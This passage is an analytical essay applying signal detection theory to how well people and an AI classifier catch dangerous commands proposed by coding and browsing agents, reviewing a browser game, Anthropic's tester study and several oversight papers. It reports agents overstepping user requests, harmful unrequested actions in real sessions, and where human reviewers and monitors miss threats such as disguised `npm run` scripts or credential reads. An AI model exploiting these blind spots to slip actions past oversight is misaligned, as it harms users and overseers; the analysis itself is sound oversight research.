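The two models predict very different effects when payoffs change. Suppose reviewers catch 30% of threats and deny 1% of safe commands. A larger penalty for misses then raises the false-denial rate to 20%. Under the model with two bell curves of equal width, the detection rate should rise to 83%. If reviewers either know a trick or don't, it should rise only to 43%, because the extra denials are guesses. Confidence ratings can also help distinguish the models, since under the second model, reviewers who don't recognise a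 trick should rate the threat about as safe as a harmless command.

Even experts sometimes disagree about which actions are threats, as players did over `cat ~/.zshrc`. Labelling mistakes are particularly harmful when threats are rare. Suppose 2% of commands are threats and the reviewers have a d' of 2 with the criterion at the midpoint. If the researchers mislabel 1 in 100 safe commands as threats, about a third of the commands labelled as threats are actually safe. The measured detection rate drops from 84% to 62%, and the measured d' falls to about 1.3.

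Medical researchers face the same difficulty because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared the diagnoses of 227 radiologists with the combined opinion of five others, all chest specialists with at least 10 years' experience. They also checked that their results held under other ways of combining opinions. A study of command approval could similarly calculate d' three times, first counting the disputed commands as threats, then counting them as safe, and then leaving them out.

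### Different thresholds and skills behind similar results

In Benk and Miller's experiment, AI recommendations lowered the criterion without a significant change in accuracy or d', so a comparison of accuracy alone would miss their effect. People working alone were reluctant to say that a theme was present, with an estimated criterion of 1.16. Recommendations lowered the criterion most when they came with an explanation. Another group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation, and their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. They averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

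People with more relevant knowledge had higher sensitivity, but knowledge had no detectable effect on the criterion. Each person did only 10 practice puzzles and 10 test puzzles, so individual estimates of d' are very rough. The shifts in the groups' criteria are more reliable, at three to six times their standard errors.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated skill from preferences in real decisions, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Assignment depended largely on who was available, so different radiologists saw similar patients. Radiologists at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and those at the 90th in 12.3%. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within 10 days. Miss rates ranged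 from 0.2% of patients at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th.

Radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also missed more cases, which would not happen if they differed only in their criterion. The researchers could not observe false diagnoses, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia, but they could still rank some radiologists by skill. Suppose two radiologists see similar groups of 1,000 patients, with the same number of true cases in each. The first diagnoses 120 patients and misses 18 cases, while the second diagnoses 90 and misses 2. The first has caught 16 fewer cases despite making 30 more diagnoses, and so must have wrongly diagnosed 46 more healthy patients. The first radiologist is therefore less skilled, with both a lower detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate.

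To estimate skill and preferences, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist chooses the best criterion given their skill and how they weigh misses against false diagnoses. Skill, measured as the correlation between what a radiologist perceives and the patient's true condition, ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists behaved as if a miss were 6.7 times as bad as a false diagnosis, and this ratio varied less, from 5.6 to 7.9. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

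Because misses are so harmful in this model, less skilled radiologists do better to diagnose more patients, and a rule that made everyone diagnose at the same rate could leave patients worse off. The estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm assumes that radiologists choose the best criterion. If they shift their criterion less than would be best, as people in payoff experiments usually do, the relative weight they give the two errors could be quite different from the estimate.

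A company could compare reviewers in the same way from its approval logs, even if it never learned which denials were mistaken. It would have to assign commands to reviewers at random and find out later which approved commands had been dangerous. The comparison would leave out threats that were never discovered, such as a script that secretly copied a password.

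## Reading the two best-known command-approval figures

Alex Wauters, who made the browser game, published its results two days before Anthropic published its tester study. On 10 August Wauters added a note to the results on scalex.dev, citing the Anthropic study as confirmation that asking people to approve everything tires them and fails to catch threats. Participants in both studies missed many threats, but the studies differ in almost everything that affects the criterion, and neither reports an overall false-denial rate.

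### Anthropic's study of paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) denied the dangerous command. Sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session denied it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts.

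That decline is harder to interpret than the overall rate because Anthropic does not report the size of the groups or whether it randomized when the command appeared. If no group did better than 17%, at most 28% of the testers, or about 300 people, can have been in the late group. If the command could appear late only in long sessions, the late group may have contained more people who click through prompts quickly, and they might have missed it early on too.

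Learning that threats are rare could also produce the whole decline. Suppose a tester starts by treating every threat frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The tester would estimate the probability that the next prompt is a threat at 1 in 7 after five safe prompts and 1 in 52 after fifty. For a tester with a d' of 1.5, that drop raises the optimal criterion by 1.43, and a rise of 0.69 is enough to lower detection from 17% to 5%. Fatigue would explain the fall equally well. If only the criterion changed, a false-denial rate that started at 3% would have dropped to about 0.5%, but Anthropic gives no false-denial rate for any part of the session.

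The article also omits most of what a reader would need to fill in the payoff matrix. The testers were paid, but Anthropic does not report how much, or whether pay depended on time, finished tasks or something else. The basis matters because a flat fee per session rewards hurrying and an hourly wage doesn't. Anthropic also does not report what the testers were told about permission prompts, whether a denial held up their work, or whether they could lose future jobs for approving something dangerous.

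The article also doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' experience. They are "professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the caption of Anthropic's chart. Someone who tests websites for a living may never have used a command line, and would then have a low d' for reasons unrelated to attention or incentives.

The missing false-denial rate may be easy to recover. Every session included ordinary prompts as well as the planted one, so if the vendor recorded the answers, the share of ordinary prompts that testers denied would give F almost exactly.

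### The browser game and its scoring

Wauters introduced the 60-second game in the scalex.dev post *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, calling the player "the last line of defense" and asking how well they can tell dangerous commands from benign ones under time pressure. Players therefore knew to look for dangerous commands before the first command appeared.

The results cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, so a typical run contained three or four. Anyone could play more than once, so one person may account for several runs. The game drew on only 37 threats and told players about their mistakes, so a returning player could recognise some commands from memory. A few people also sent invented scores straight to the server, including one for reviewing 465 commands in a minute. Wauters does not say whether the statistics exclude these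 scores.

Wauters's two posts and Wirbelwind's forum thread don't give the number of points for each outcome, so nobody can calculate the optimal criterion for the game. The scores that players posted in the thread show roughly what the rules rewarded on the first day. One player caught all eight threats and scored 2,343. Less than an hour later, another reported scoring 6,711 by denying every command. That was almost three times as much, presumably because denying commands without reading them left time for many more.

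Wauters announced a fix less than seven hours after launch, a minute after announcing that the game now showed the distribution of scores. The published statistics start after launch, so most of the recorded runs probably used the revised rules. Among the recorded runs, the median score was 350, a score of 2,800 reached the top 5%, and 32.9% ended below zero.

Wauters also changed the answer key. When a player objected that `npm install` can alter a project's list of dependencies, Wauters replaced it with a stricter command so that the item would still count as safe. Another player refused `npm config set registry https://npm.internal`, which changes where a project downloads its packages from. Wauters agreed that this warranted caution and wrote that the command would move to one of the threat categories. The results still list it as the most over-blocked safe command, denied by 59% of players.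 Either Wauters never moved it or the statistics use the old label.

Players disputed other labels too. The game counted `kill $(lsof -t -i:3000)` as safe, but 43% of players blocked it. The command frees a network port by stopping whatever is using it, and one commenter pointed out that this could also close a browser with a page open on that port. Another did not see why listing the file names in a documents folder was a threat. And 45.9% of players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints the contested settings file. Because the game scores answers against its own labels, players who disagree with a label look less able than they are.

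### What the 66.3% counts

The results give a "mean accuracy" of 66.3%, which Wauters explains as missing one threat in three. That would make it a detection rate, but accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. If 66.3% is accuracy in the usual sense, and players detected 75% of the threats, which were 34% of commands, then they denied 38% of safe commands, for a d' of about 1.

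The miss rates for each kind of threat give some reason for caution. The last column of the table shows z(H), the number of standard deviations by which the peak of the threat curve lies to the right of the players' line for denial.

| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate | Distance to the right of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /` | 11.7% | 1.19 |
| Persistent change | Hijacking the settings of git | 23.8% | 0.71 |
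| Sending data out or running outside code | `curl` to an unknown address | 33.4% | 0.43 |
| Reaching beyond the project | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | 35.0% | 0.39 |
| `npm run analyze` alone | | 64.7% | −0.38 |

If these four categories cover all the threats, players could have missed 33.7% overall only if fewer than one threat in eight came from the first two categories. More likely, the 66.3% figure averages the runs with equal weight. A player who denied every command as fast as possible saw many commands and missed no threats, which lowers the miss rate per threat, but that run counts no more than any other in the average. The detection rate per threat may therefore be higher than 66.3%.

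Players who ignored the commands hardly affect the average. The 7% who approved everything caught no threats, and without them the average would be 71%. Those who blocked everything raise the average. They are at most 14.4% of players, the difference between the 35.2% who caught every threat and the 20.8% who did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. If all of that 14.4% blocked everything, removing both groups would leave an average of 66%. Catching every threat also doesn't take much skill when there are only three or four. A player with a two-thirds chance of catching each one would catch them all in about a quarter of runs.

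The distances in the table are more informative than the overall rate. The same players judged every category at the same threat frequency and under the same penalties. If they used one criterion throughout and the curves have equal width, the differences between categories don't depend on the missing false-denial rate. Commands that were obviously destructive looked 0.8 standard deviations more dangerous than attempts to read passwords.

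On the same scale, the safe command `rm -rf dist/` scores −0.13 because players denied it 45% of the time. It looked more dangerous to them than `npm run analyze`, even though the game printed the malicious script behind `npm run analyze` in the agent's log just above the prompt. Two other threats that hid a script behind a familiar name, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, were also among the eight most missed. Players approved these three commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of that kind. They had about six seconds per command, so many probably judged the name and never read the log.

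### Two designs side by side

| | Anthropic | scalex.dev |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | Volunteers, over 40,000 runs |
| Apparent purpose | A coding study | Catching dangerous commands |
| Threats | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| Difficulty | "Clearly dangerous" | From blatant to disguised |
| Time limit | Not reported | 60 seconds |
| Cost of a miss | Not reported, but no damage | Points and time |
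| Cost of a false denial | Not reported | Points and time |
| Detection rate | 13.6% | 66.3% |
| False-denial rate | Not reported | 43% to 59% for three commands, no overall rate |

Most of these differences would lead the players to deny commands more readily. They expected threats, met them constantly and lost points for each one they let through. Forum commenters noticed this. One wrote that real fatigue comes from accepting hundreds of obviously safe commands during a working day. Another proposed a more realistic version with long runs of routine file edits and then a sudden `npm publish`. Anthropic's design is close to that proposal.

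### Whether the two groups could be equally able

To compare the testers' and players' ability, a reader has to assume a false-denial rate for each group. Production data offer a rough guide for the testers. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, though an earlier Anthropic figure was about 7%. Nearly all prompts are presumably safe, so at a 3% rejection rate those users' false-denial rate can't be much above 3%. The three published rates for the players, 43% to 59%, are for the safe commands that looked worst, so the average over all safe commands was probably well below 43%.

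| Study | Assumed false-denial rate (F) | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, H = 13.6% | 7% | 0.4 | 1.29 |
| | 3% | 0.8 | 1.49 |
| | 1% | 1.2 | 1.71 |
| | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.84 |
| Players, H = 66.3% | 30% | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| | 20% | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| | 10% | 1.7 | 0.43 |

The two ranges of d' overlap. If the testers denied 1% of safe commands and the players denied 21%, a d' of 1.2 fits both studies, and the gap between the 14% and 66% detection rates comes entirely from a difference of about 1.5 in the criterion. Threat frequency alone could explain that difference. If the testers had known that one prompt in 50 was a threat, and had responded to this as strongly as Zheng's participants responded to stated odds, their criterion would have been about 2 higher than the players'.

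Equal ability looks less likely when similar commands are compared. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so the fairest comparison is with the game's obviously destructive threats, of which players caught 88.3%. That rate implies a d' of 1.7 if players denied 30% of safe commands, and 2.5 if they denied 10%. The testers could match even the lower value only if they denied at most about one safe command in 400. People who approve nearly everything could have a denial rate that low, but this leaves much less room for equal ability than the first comparison suggests.

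Testers who knew as much as the players could still have a lower d' if they read fewer of the prompts. For example, testers who read 15% of the prompts and caught 90% of the threats they read would have a detection rate of 13.5%. Someone playing a one-minute game about dangerous commands has much more reason to look at each command than someone in the second hour of a coding task. The players also chose to play, and many came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so they may have been more motivated and known more about the command line.

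### The comparison with automated review

Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on the same planted commands. In auto mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) replaces the person who clicks approve. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers denied.

These numbers imply that the testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and 5% of those it let through. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, or less clearly dangerous than intended. Requiring approval from both the classifier and these testers would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

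The August article gives no false-block rate for auto mode, but Anthropic reported in its earlier account of building the feature that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions from its employees' sessions. Combined with the 89% detection rate, this gives a d' of 3.9.

This makes the classifier's advantage much harder to attribute to payoffs than the players' was. If the testers denied more than 0.4% of safe commands, the classifier did better on both rates, and no payoffs or threat frequency would make the testers the better reviewers. Even if they denied fewer, their d' would match the classifier's only if they denied about one safe command in three million.

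The two rates come from different tests, however, and probably from different versions of the classifier. Before the August article, Anthropic strengthened auto mode with help from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic attributes most of this drop to giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. More context ought to raise sensitivity, but without a new false-block rate, a reader can't rule out that part of the gain came from blocking more readily.

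The classifier has a fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first stage flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of actions where Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. With both stages, the classifier missed 17% of the former but blocked only 0.4% of the latter. The second stage made the classifier better at telling the two kinds of action apart, raising d' from 2.9 to 3.6, but detection fell because the criterion also rose.

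The miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It is still a useful warning because the actions were an agent's real mistakes, not planted commands. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A planted command probably makes this error less likely, since nothing the tester asked for would seem to justify it. Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier was "arguably a regression".

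The comparison is also unequal because the classifier's only job is to apply more than twenty rules about what to block, while the testers had a coding task to finish and, as far as Anthropic reports, no instructions about danger. A fair test of which is better at recognising threats would give people the same rules and a reason to apply them. The unequal comparison is more suitable for deciding which default protects an inattentive user.

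### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how much harm an action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as harmful as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%, and the rate was lower than with manual approval at every level of severity.

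Unlike the tester study, these data come from real projects with real losses. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often sessions in each mode are flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000. Auto mode would then be slightly worse despite its lower percentage. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

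Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different projects, habits or employers from those who didn't. An experienced programmer might prefer auto mode and also give clearer instructions, which would reduce harm no matter how the commands were reviewed.

Even a fair comparison of the two modes would not measure how well people review commands, because many commands in manual mode never reach a person. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. For 43% of users, these included rules for programs such as Python that can run almost any code, and another 5% allowed every command. Auto mode ignores such broad rules and checks the commands. Some of its advantage could come from reviewing commands that manual mode runs without review. That would be a good reason to prefer auto mode,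 but it is irrelevant to the 13.6% figure.

### Whether 13.6% describes typical users

The best defence of Anthropic's study is that it was designed to measure what people do when they are busy with something else, not how well they can detect threats. A company choosing a default setting needs to know this, and a warning about danger would have spoiled the test. By this standard, the low detection rate answers the company's question whether it comes from poor knowledge, boredom or a sensible response to weak incentives. The study's conditions were also much closer to ordinary use than the game's, because threats were rare, unannounced and surrounded by routine prompts.

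Anthropic cites the 97% approval rate in production as a sign that many users click through reflexively. The rate is weak evidence of that, because if almost every prompt is safe, a perfect reviewer would approve even more than 97%. Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which users reject 39% of the time. But plans often need changing for reasons unrelated to danger, and rejecting one early saves work, whereas rejecting a routine command usually delays it. Someone who paid equal attention to both would therefore still reject plans far more often than commands.

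The defence also assumes that the testers had the same reasons to be careful as typical users. But the testers had no files of their own at risk, whereas a destructive command can destroy a week of a programmer's work. Suppose a tester has a d' of 1.5, and real stakes would make a miss 10 times as bad. If the tester responded to this change as weakly as Zheng's participants did to unequal payoffs, detection would rise from 13.6% to about 28%, and false denials from 0.5% to 2%. Detection could rise further if the stakes also led people to read more carefully.

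The threat frequency differs from ordinary use in the opposite direction. Each tester saw one dangerous command in a single session, and more than 70% saw it within their first 50 prompts. Someone who uses a coding agent every day may approve thousands of harmless commands before seeing a dangerous one. If the decline from 17% to 5% reflects growing familiarity with safe prompts, and that familiarity carries over from one day to the next, such a user might catch fewer than 5% of dangerous commands. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than people working alone.

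Anthropic's data cannot show whether the lack of stakes or the frequency of threats had the larger effect. The 13.6% figure is a sound estimate for unwarned testers with little to lose, but the true rate for programmers working on their own code could be well above or below it.

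## Finding the hidden incentives in other oversight studies

Like Anthropic, other researchers who study people supervising AI agents leave most of the payoff matrix unreported. They usually say what they paid participants, but a reader has to work out the other payoffs from the instructions, buttons and questionnaires. A reader can recover most of them by asking five questions.

- What does the study pay people for? It may pay by the session or by the hour. A bonus for each correct answer makes both kinds of mistake equally costly.
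- What does a denial cost? It may take extra clicks, require a written reason or stop a task that the participant wants to finish, and each of these raises the criterion.
- What happens after a miss? The participant may lose money, see an error message or never find out.
- What do participants know about threats? They may hear about threats in the instructions, or learn how common they are only from the items themselves.
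- What does the study record if the participant does nothing? If the default is approval, a daydreaming participant counts as someone who approved.

The answers suggest where participants had reason to set the criterion. To work out where they actually set it, a reader also needs the false-denial rate, which can be measured only if the study includes safe items.

Four recent studies show how much the answers vary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked people to supervise a personal assistant. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) had people check a web-browsing agent's answers. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants watched an agent use manipulative websites, and in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), participants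 worked with agents that an attacker had compromised.

| | Yan | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Tang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10 flat | Not reported | $25 an hour | €9 an hour |
| Cost of a denial | One click | One click | Skipping the task | Writing a description |
| Cost of a miss | None | None | None | None |
| Instructions about threats | "No right or wrong answers" | Judge whether the answer is correct | None | Work naturally, with warnings that varied by group |
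| Default | None | None | Approval | None, but "No" is quickest |
| Safe items | 11 of 18 | Half | None | None |

In the last two columns, a "denial" means skipping the agent's video or reporting that something seemed wrong, since neither study had a deny button.

### What researchers report about pay

None of the four papers mentions a bonus, though bonuses are common in related research. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with help from an AI. These papers date from before December 2023, so they mostly predate research on supervising agents. Of the 97, 88 described part of an incentive scheme and 52 mentioned a bonus. The review reports that 41 of the 88 mentioned base pay and no bonus, but its other totals imply 36.

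Most bonuses depended on performance, usually accuracy. Others rewarded people for completing an optional survey or depended partly on luck, for example when researchers picked one answer at random and paid $1 if it was correct. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the size of a bonus.

An accuracy bonus can reward poor oversight. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of answers right. In an approval study where 2% of cases are threats, a participant could earn that bonus by approving everything, which would be correct 98% of the time. Even at the browser game's threat frequency of 34%, approving everything would be correct 66% of the time, just enough to earn the bonus.

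Some papers also used penalties, though the review doesn't count them. In one, a correct prediction earned 5 cents and a wrong one lost 2 cents. The penalty raises the cost of a mistake from 5 to 7 cents, which may encourage effort. But it applies equally to both kinds of mistake, so the optimal criterion doesn't change.

Only 36 papers gave a purpose for their incentives, usually to make the experiment more realistic, for instance by motivating participants, holding their attention or simulating high stakes. Twelve discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and the few that varied the payments reached mixed conclusions. Five described how the payments were explained to participants. In one, the researchers promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone. A reader calculating that study's payoffs should use the promised terms, because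 participants made their decisions without knowing that everyone would get the bonus.

Kaur and colleagues propose a template for reporting the purpose of an incentive scheme, the base pay, the bonus and the rule that converts performance into money. A completed template would cover the first question on the checklist and part of the third. It would omit how long a denial delays the task, how often participants expected threats and what the software does when nobody responds.

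The researchers also considered paying people more for being right when the AI is wrong. They decided against it for a study of how much people rely on AI, because the payment would encourage the behaviour they wanted to measure. In an approval study, the same payment would make a miss costlier than a false denial.

### Approving an assistant's actions

Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven overstepped them, such as reading the user's private messages. The analysis includes 113 participants, divided between three designs:

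- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people decided only the 10 actions that an AI model passed on to them. The model had allowed the other eight.
- 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They then decided whatever fell under "ask".

The table treats overstepping actions as threats and necessary actions as safe. The second row covers only the decisions that people made themselves.

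| Design | Detection rate (H) | False-denial rate (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| After automated review | 53.9% | 11% | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Standing rules | 39.6% | Unclear | | |

The false-denial rate for automated review should count only the necessary actions that people decided. The model had already allowed eight of the eleven necessary actions, so each participant could deny only three. Participants denied about 15 in 132 decisions, a rate of 11%. They completed 96.9% of all the necessary actions, but using the remaining 3.1% as the false-denial rate would give a d' of 2.0 and make this group look better than the people who decided everything.

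The d' of 1.3 doesn't show that they were worse, either. The three necessary actions that reached them were binning a promotional email, paying $35 for the ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. These seem easier to mistake for overstepping than checking the travel time is. The people who decided everything made 22 false denials. If all 22 were on these three actions, their d' for the same ten actions would be only 1.0. The false-denial rate for each action would show whether either group was worse.

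The first row is the most useful result in the four studies because it gives both rates from several hundred decisions. The 95% interval for d' is about 1.5 to 2.1, though it may be somewhat wider because each person made 18 decisions. These participants could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well and leaned towards approval.

The checklist helps explain that leaning. Participants received $10 however they answered, so they had no financial reason to spend long on a decision, and they averaged about eight seconds. A bad approval cost them nothing, since the $25 lounge pass and the bank account were fictional. A denial took one click, as did an approval, but it stopped the assistant from doing something that might be helpful.

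If these participants chose the best criterion for their own preferences, they considered blocking a necessary action about twice as bad as allowing an unwanted one. If they responded to payoffs as weakly as the participants in Zheng's dot experiment, they considered it about 13 times as bad. Their true preference could be inside or outside this range, so the criterion is a poor measure of how much people value being protected.

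Other features of the study probably made people deny more actions than they would at home. Almost 40% of the actions overstepped the task. Participants also got a preview of these oversteps, which people using a real assistant would not. Before starting, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking, and five of the questions described actions the user had not requested. These included buying an optional pass, posting publicly about the user and reading private messages, all of which the assistant later tried to do.

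### When an approval is a preference

The instructions also make approvals hard to interpret. Yan told participants that there were no right or wrong answers and asked them to make decisions as if supervising a new assistant, but did not tell them to deny everything outside the assigned task. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have noticed that it was an extra and wanted it anyway.

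The clearest case is a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. It counts as overstepping because the task didn't mention a call, but 88% of the people who decided on every action approved it. They approved each of the other six overstepping actions 21% to 35% of the time. Leaving out the call raises the detection rate from 60% to 68% and d' from 1.8 to 2.0. Counting it as a safe action also gives a d' of 2.0.

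Participants' earlier answers provide a stricter test. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned an overstepping action similar to one the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. These approvals are harder to explain as settled preferences. Participants may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or clicked without thinking.

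This group also blocked the least overstepping, even though its members had written the rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. People who strongly objected to an action may have chosen "never", leaving more lenient people to answer the prompts. But that can't fully explain the low blocking rate, because the 39.6% in the table already includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

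A higher criterion is a plausible explanation. Yan recruited some of this group later, without randomizing, but also reports results for the 16 members who were randomly assigned. Those 16 blocked 25 percentage points less overstepping than people who decided every action, and completed about 4 points more of the necessary actions. However, five of the necessary actions fell outside the four rules and ran automatically, which would reduce false denials even if people judged actions the same way.

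The 60% therefore still holds as an estimate of how often people stop an assistant from exceeding its instructions when such actions are common and don't harm them. It is a weaker measure of how often people notice these actions. Asking "Did you request this?" after each decision would distinguish noticing from stopping.

### Checking an agent's answers

The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The paper doesn't mention payment. Employees may care about looking competent or helping colleagues, and these motives could matter more than a small fee.

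In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Working with the agent, they got 1 of 9 pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. These failure rates don't measure detection, because a person could notice an error and still fail to fix it. The agent guessed the price of a child's ticket in six of the aquarium tasks. Three people noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

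The other two studies asked people to judge finished answers, some correct and some wrong. The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The third compared the original interface with a new one built around the specification. The paper's percentages and average confidence scores imply the counts below. The estimates of d' and c use the log-linear correction because two of the false-denial rates are 0%.

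| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers not accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 1 of 12 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Linked text | 12 of 23 | 2 of 12 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 0 of 12 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Original interface | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| New interface | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The flowchart and the linked text have the same estimated sensitivity (d'), although the detection rate was 39% with the flowchart and 52% with the linked text. People may have been more willing to reject an answer when they saw the linked text. The numbers are too small to be sure, because one more false denial would change d' noticeably. The three displays also came with different tasks, and the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a right answer for some of the tasks.

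The final study is better controlled because the researchers balanced the tasks between the two interfaces. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues consider too small to be meaningful. The whole gain comes from two fewer false denials. People caught the same number of wrong answers as before, but took about 40 seconds less to catch each one. The apparent rise in d' from 1.4 to 2.2 is about as large as its standard error.

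Confidence changed more. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who wrongly accepted an answer rated their confidence at 3.6 with the original interface and 4.8 with the new one. For rightly accepted answers, the ratings fell from 5.1 to 4.7. Low confidence therefore signaled that an accepted answer might be wrong only with the original interface, which counts against the idea that the new one improved sensitivity. The researchers could combine the yes-or-no answers with the confidence ratings to draw an ROC curve for each interface, though it would be rough with only 48 decisions per interface.

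Judged by the checklist, little in this study pushed participants towards either response. "Yes" and "No" each took one click, and participants had to explain their choice either way. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, so threat frequency favoured neither response. Participants still leaned towards acceptance. Some explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which suggests that the evidence misled them rather than the payoffs.

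The conditions encouraged effort. Participants had about five minutes per answer, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. The detection rate of 54% (95% interval roughly 35% to 72%) can therefore be read as the rate for attentive, experienced users. Busy users would probably catch fewer errors.

### When letting a video play counts as approval

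Tang and colleagues built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that steers people towards something they may not want. For example, one site had a box already ticked to share personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching a recording of it. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

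A participant who stopped paying attention would therefore approve everything. In most studies with this default, inattention lowers the detection rate, but here it could produce a high score because the agent often avoided the dark pattern by itself. When the researchers tested Operator without supervision, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and paused to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings show the same behaviour, a participant who paid no attention to them would have avoided at least 69% of the dark patterns.

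Splitting the tasks this way changes what the results mean. The table shows the average avoidance rate in each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Working alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Operator avoided the dark pattern (11) | 90% | 98% |
| Operator paused to ask (5) | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision made people less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in 10, no change in four and a decline in two. For the 11 tasks in the first row, the 98% mostly reflects the agent's behavior. The five tasks in the second row depended more on the participant. The improvement there is large, but only about 11 people did each task under each condition.

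Even that improvement may not reflect better recognition. The agent's question could have alerted people to a decision they would otherwise have missed. Participants also often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided dark patterns they had not identified. They had little reason to continue, since they were shopping with invented personal details and were paid by the hour.

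People also reported noticing fewer dark patterns when they supervised. The share of answers reporting none rose from 59% to 66%. People may have avoided dark patterns better while noticing fewer because the agent did much of the work and they skipped the rest more readily.

Every website contained a dark pattern, so the study has no false-denial rate. A participant who skipped every video would have had a perfect score. The avoidance rates can show how often a person and this agent together escape a dark pattern, but they don't measure people's ability to detect one.

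### When reporting a problem means more writing

Li and colleagues measured awareness with a questionnaire. The 303 participants first worked through three tasks each with an agent, without knowing that the study was about security. They then answered whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted anyone who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" as having noticed.

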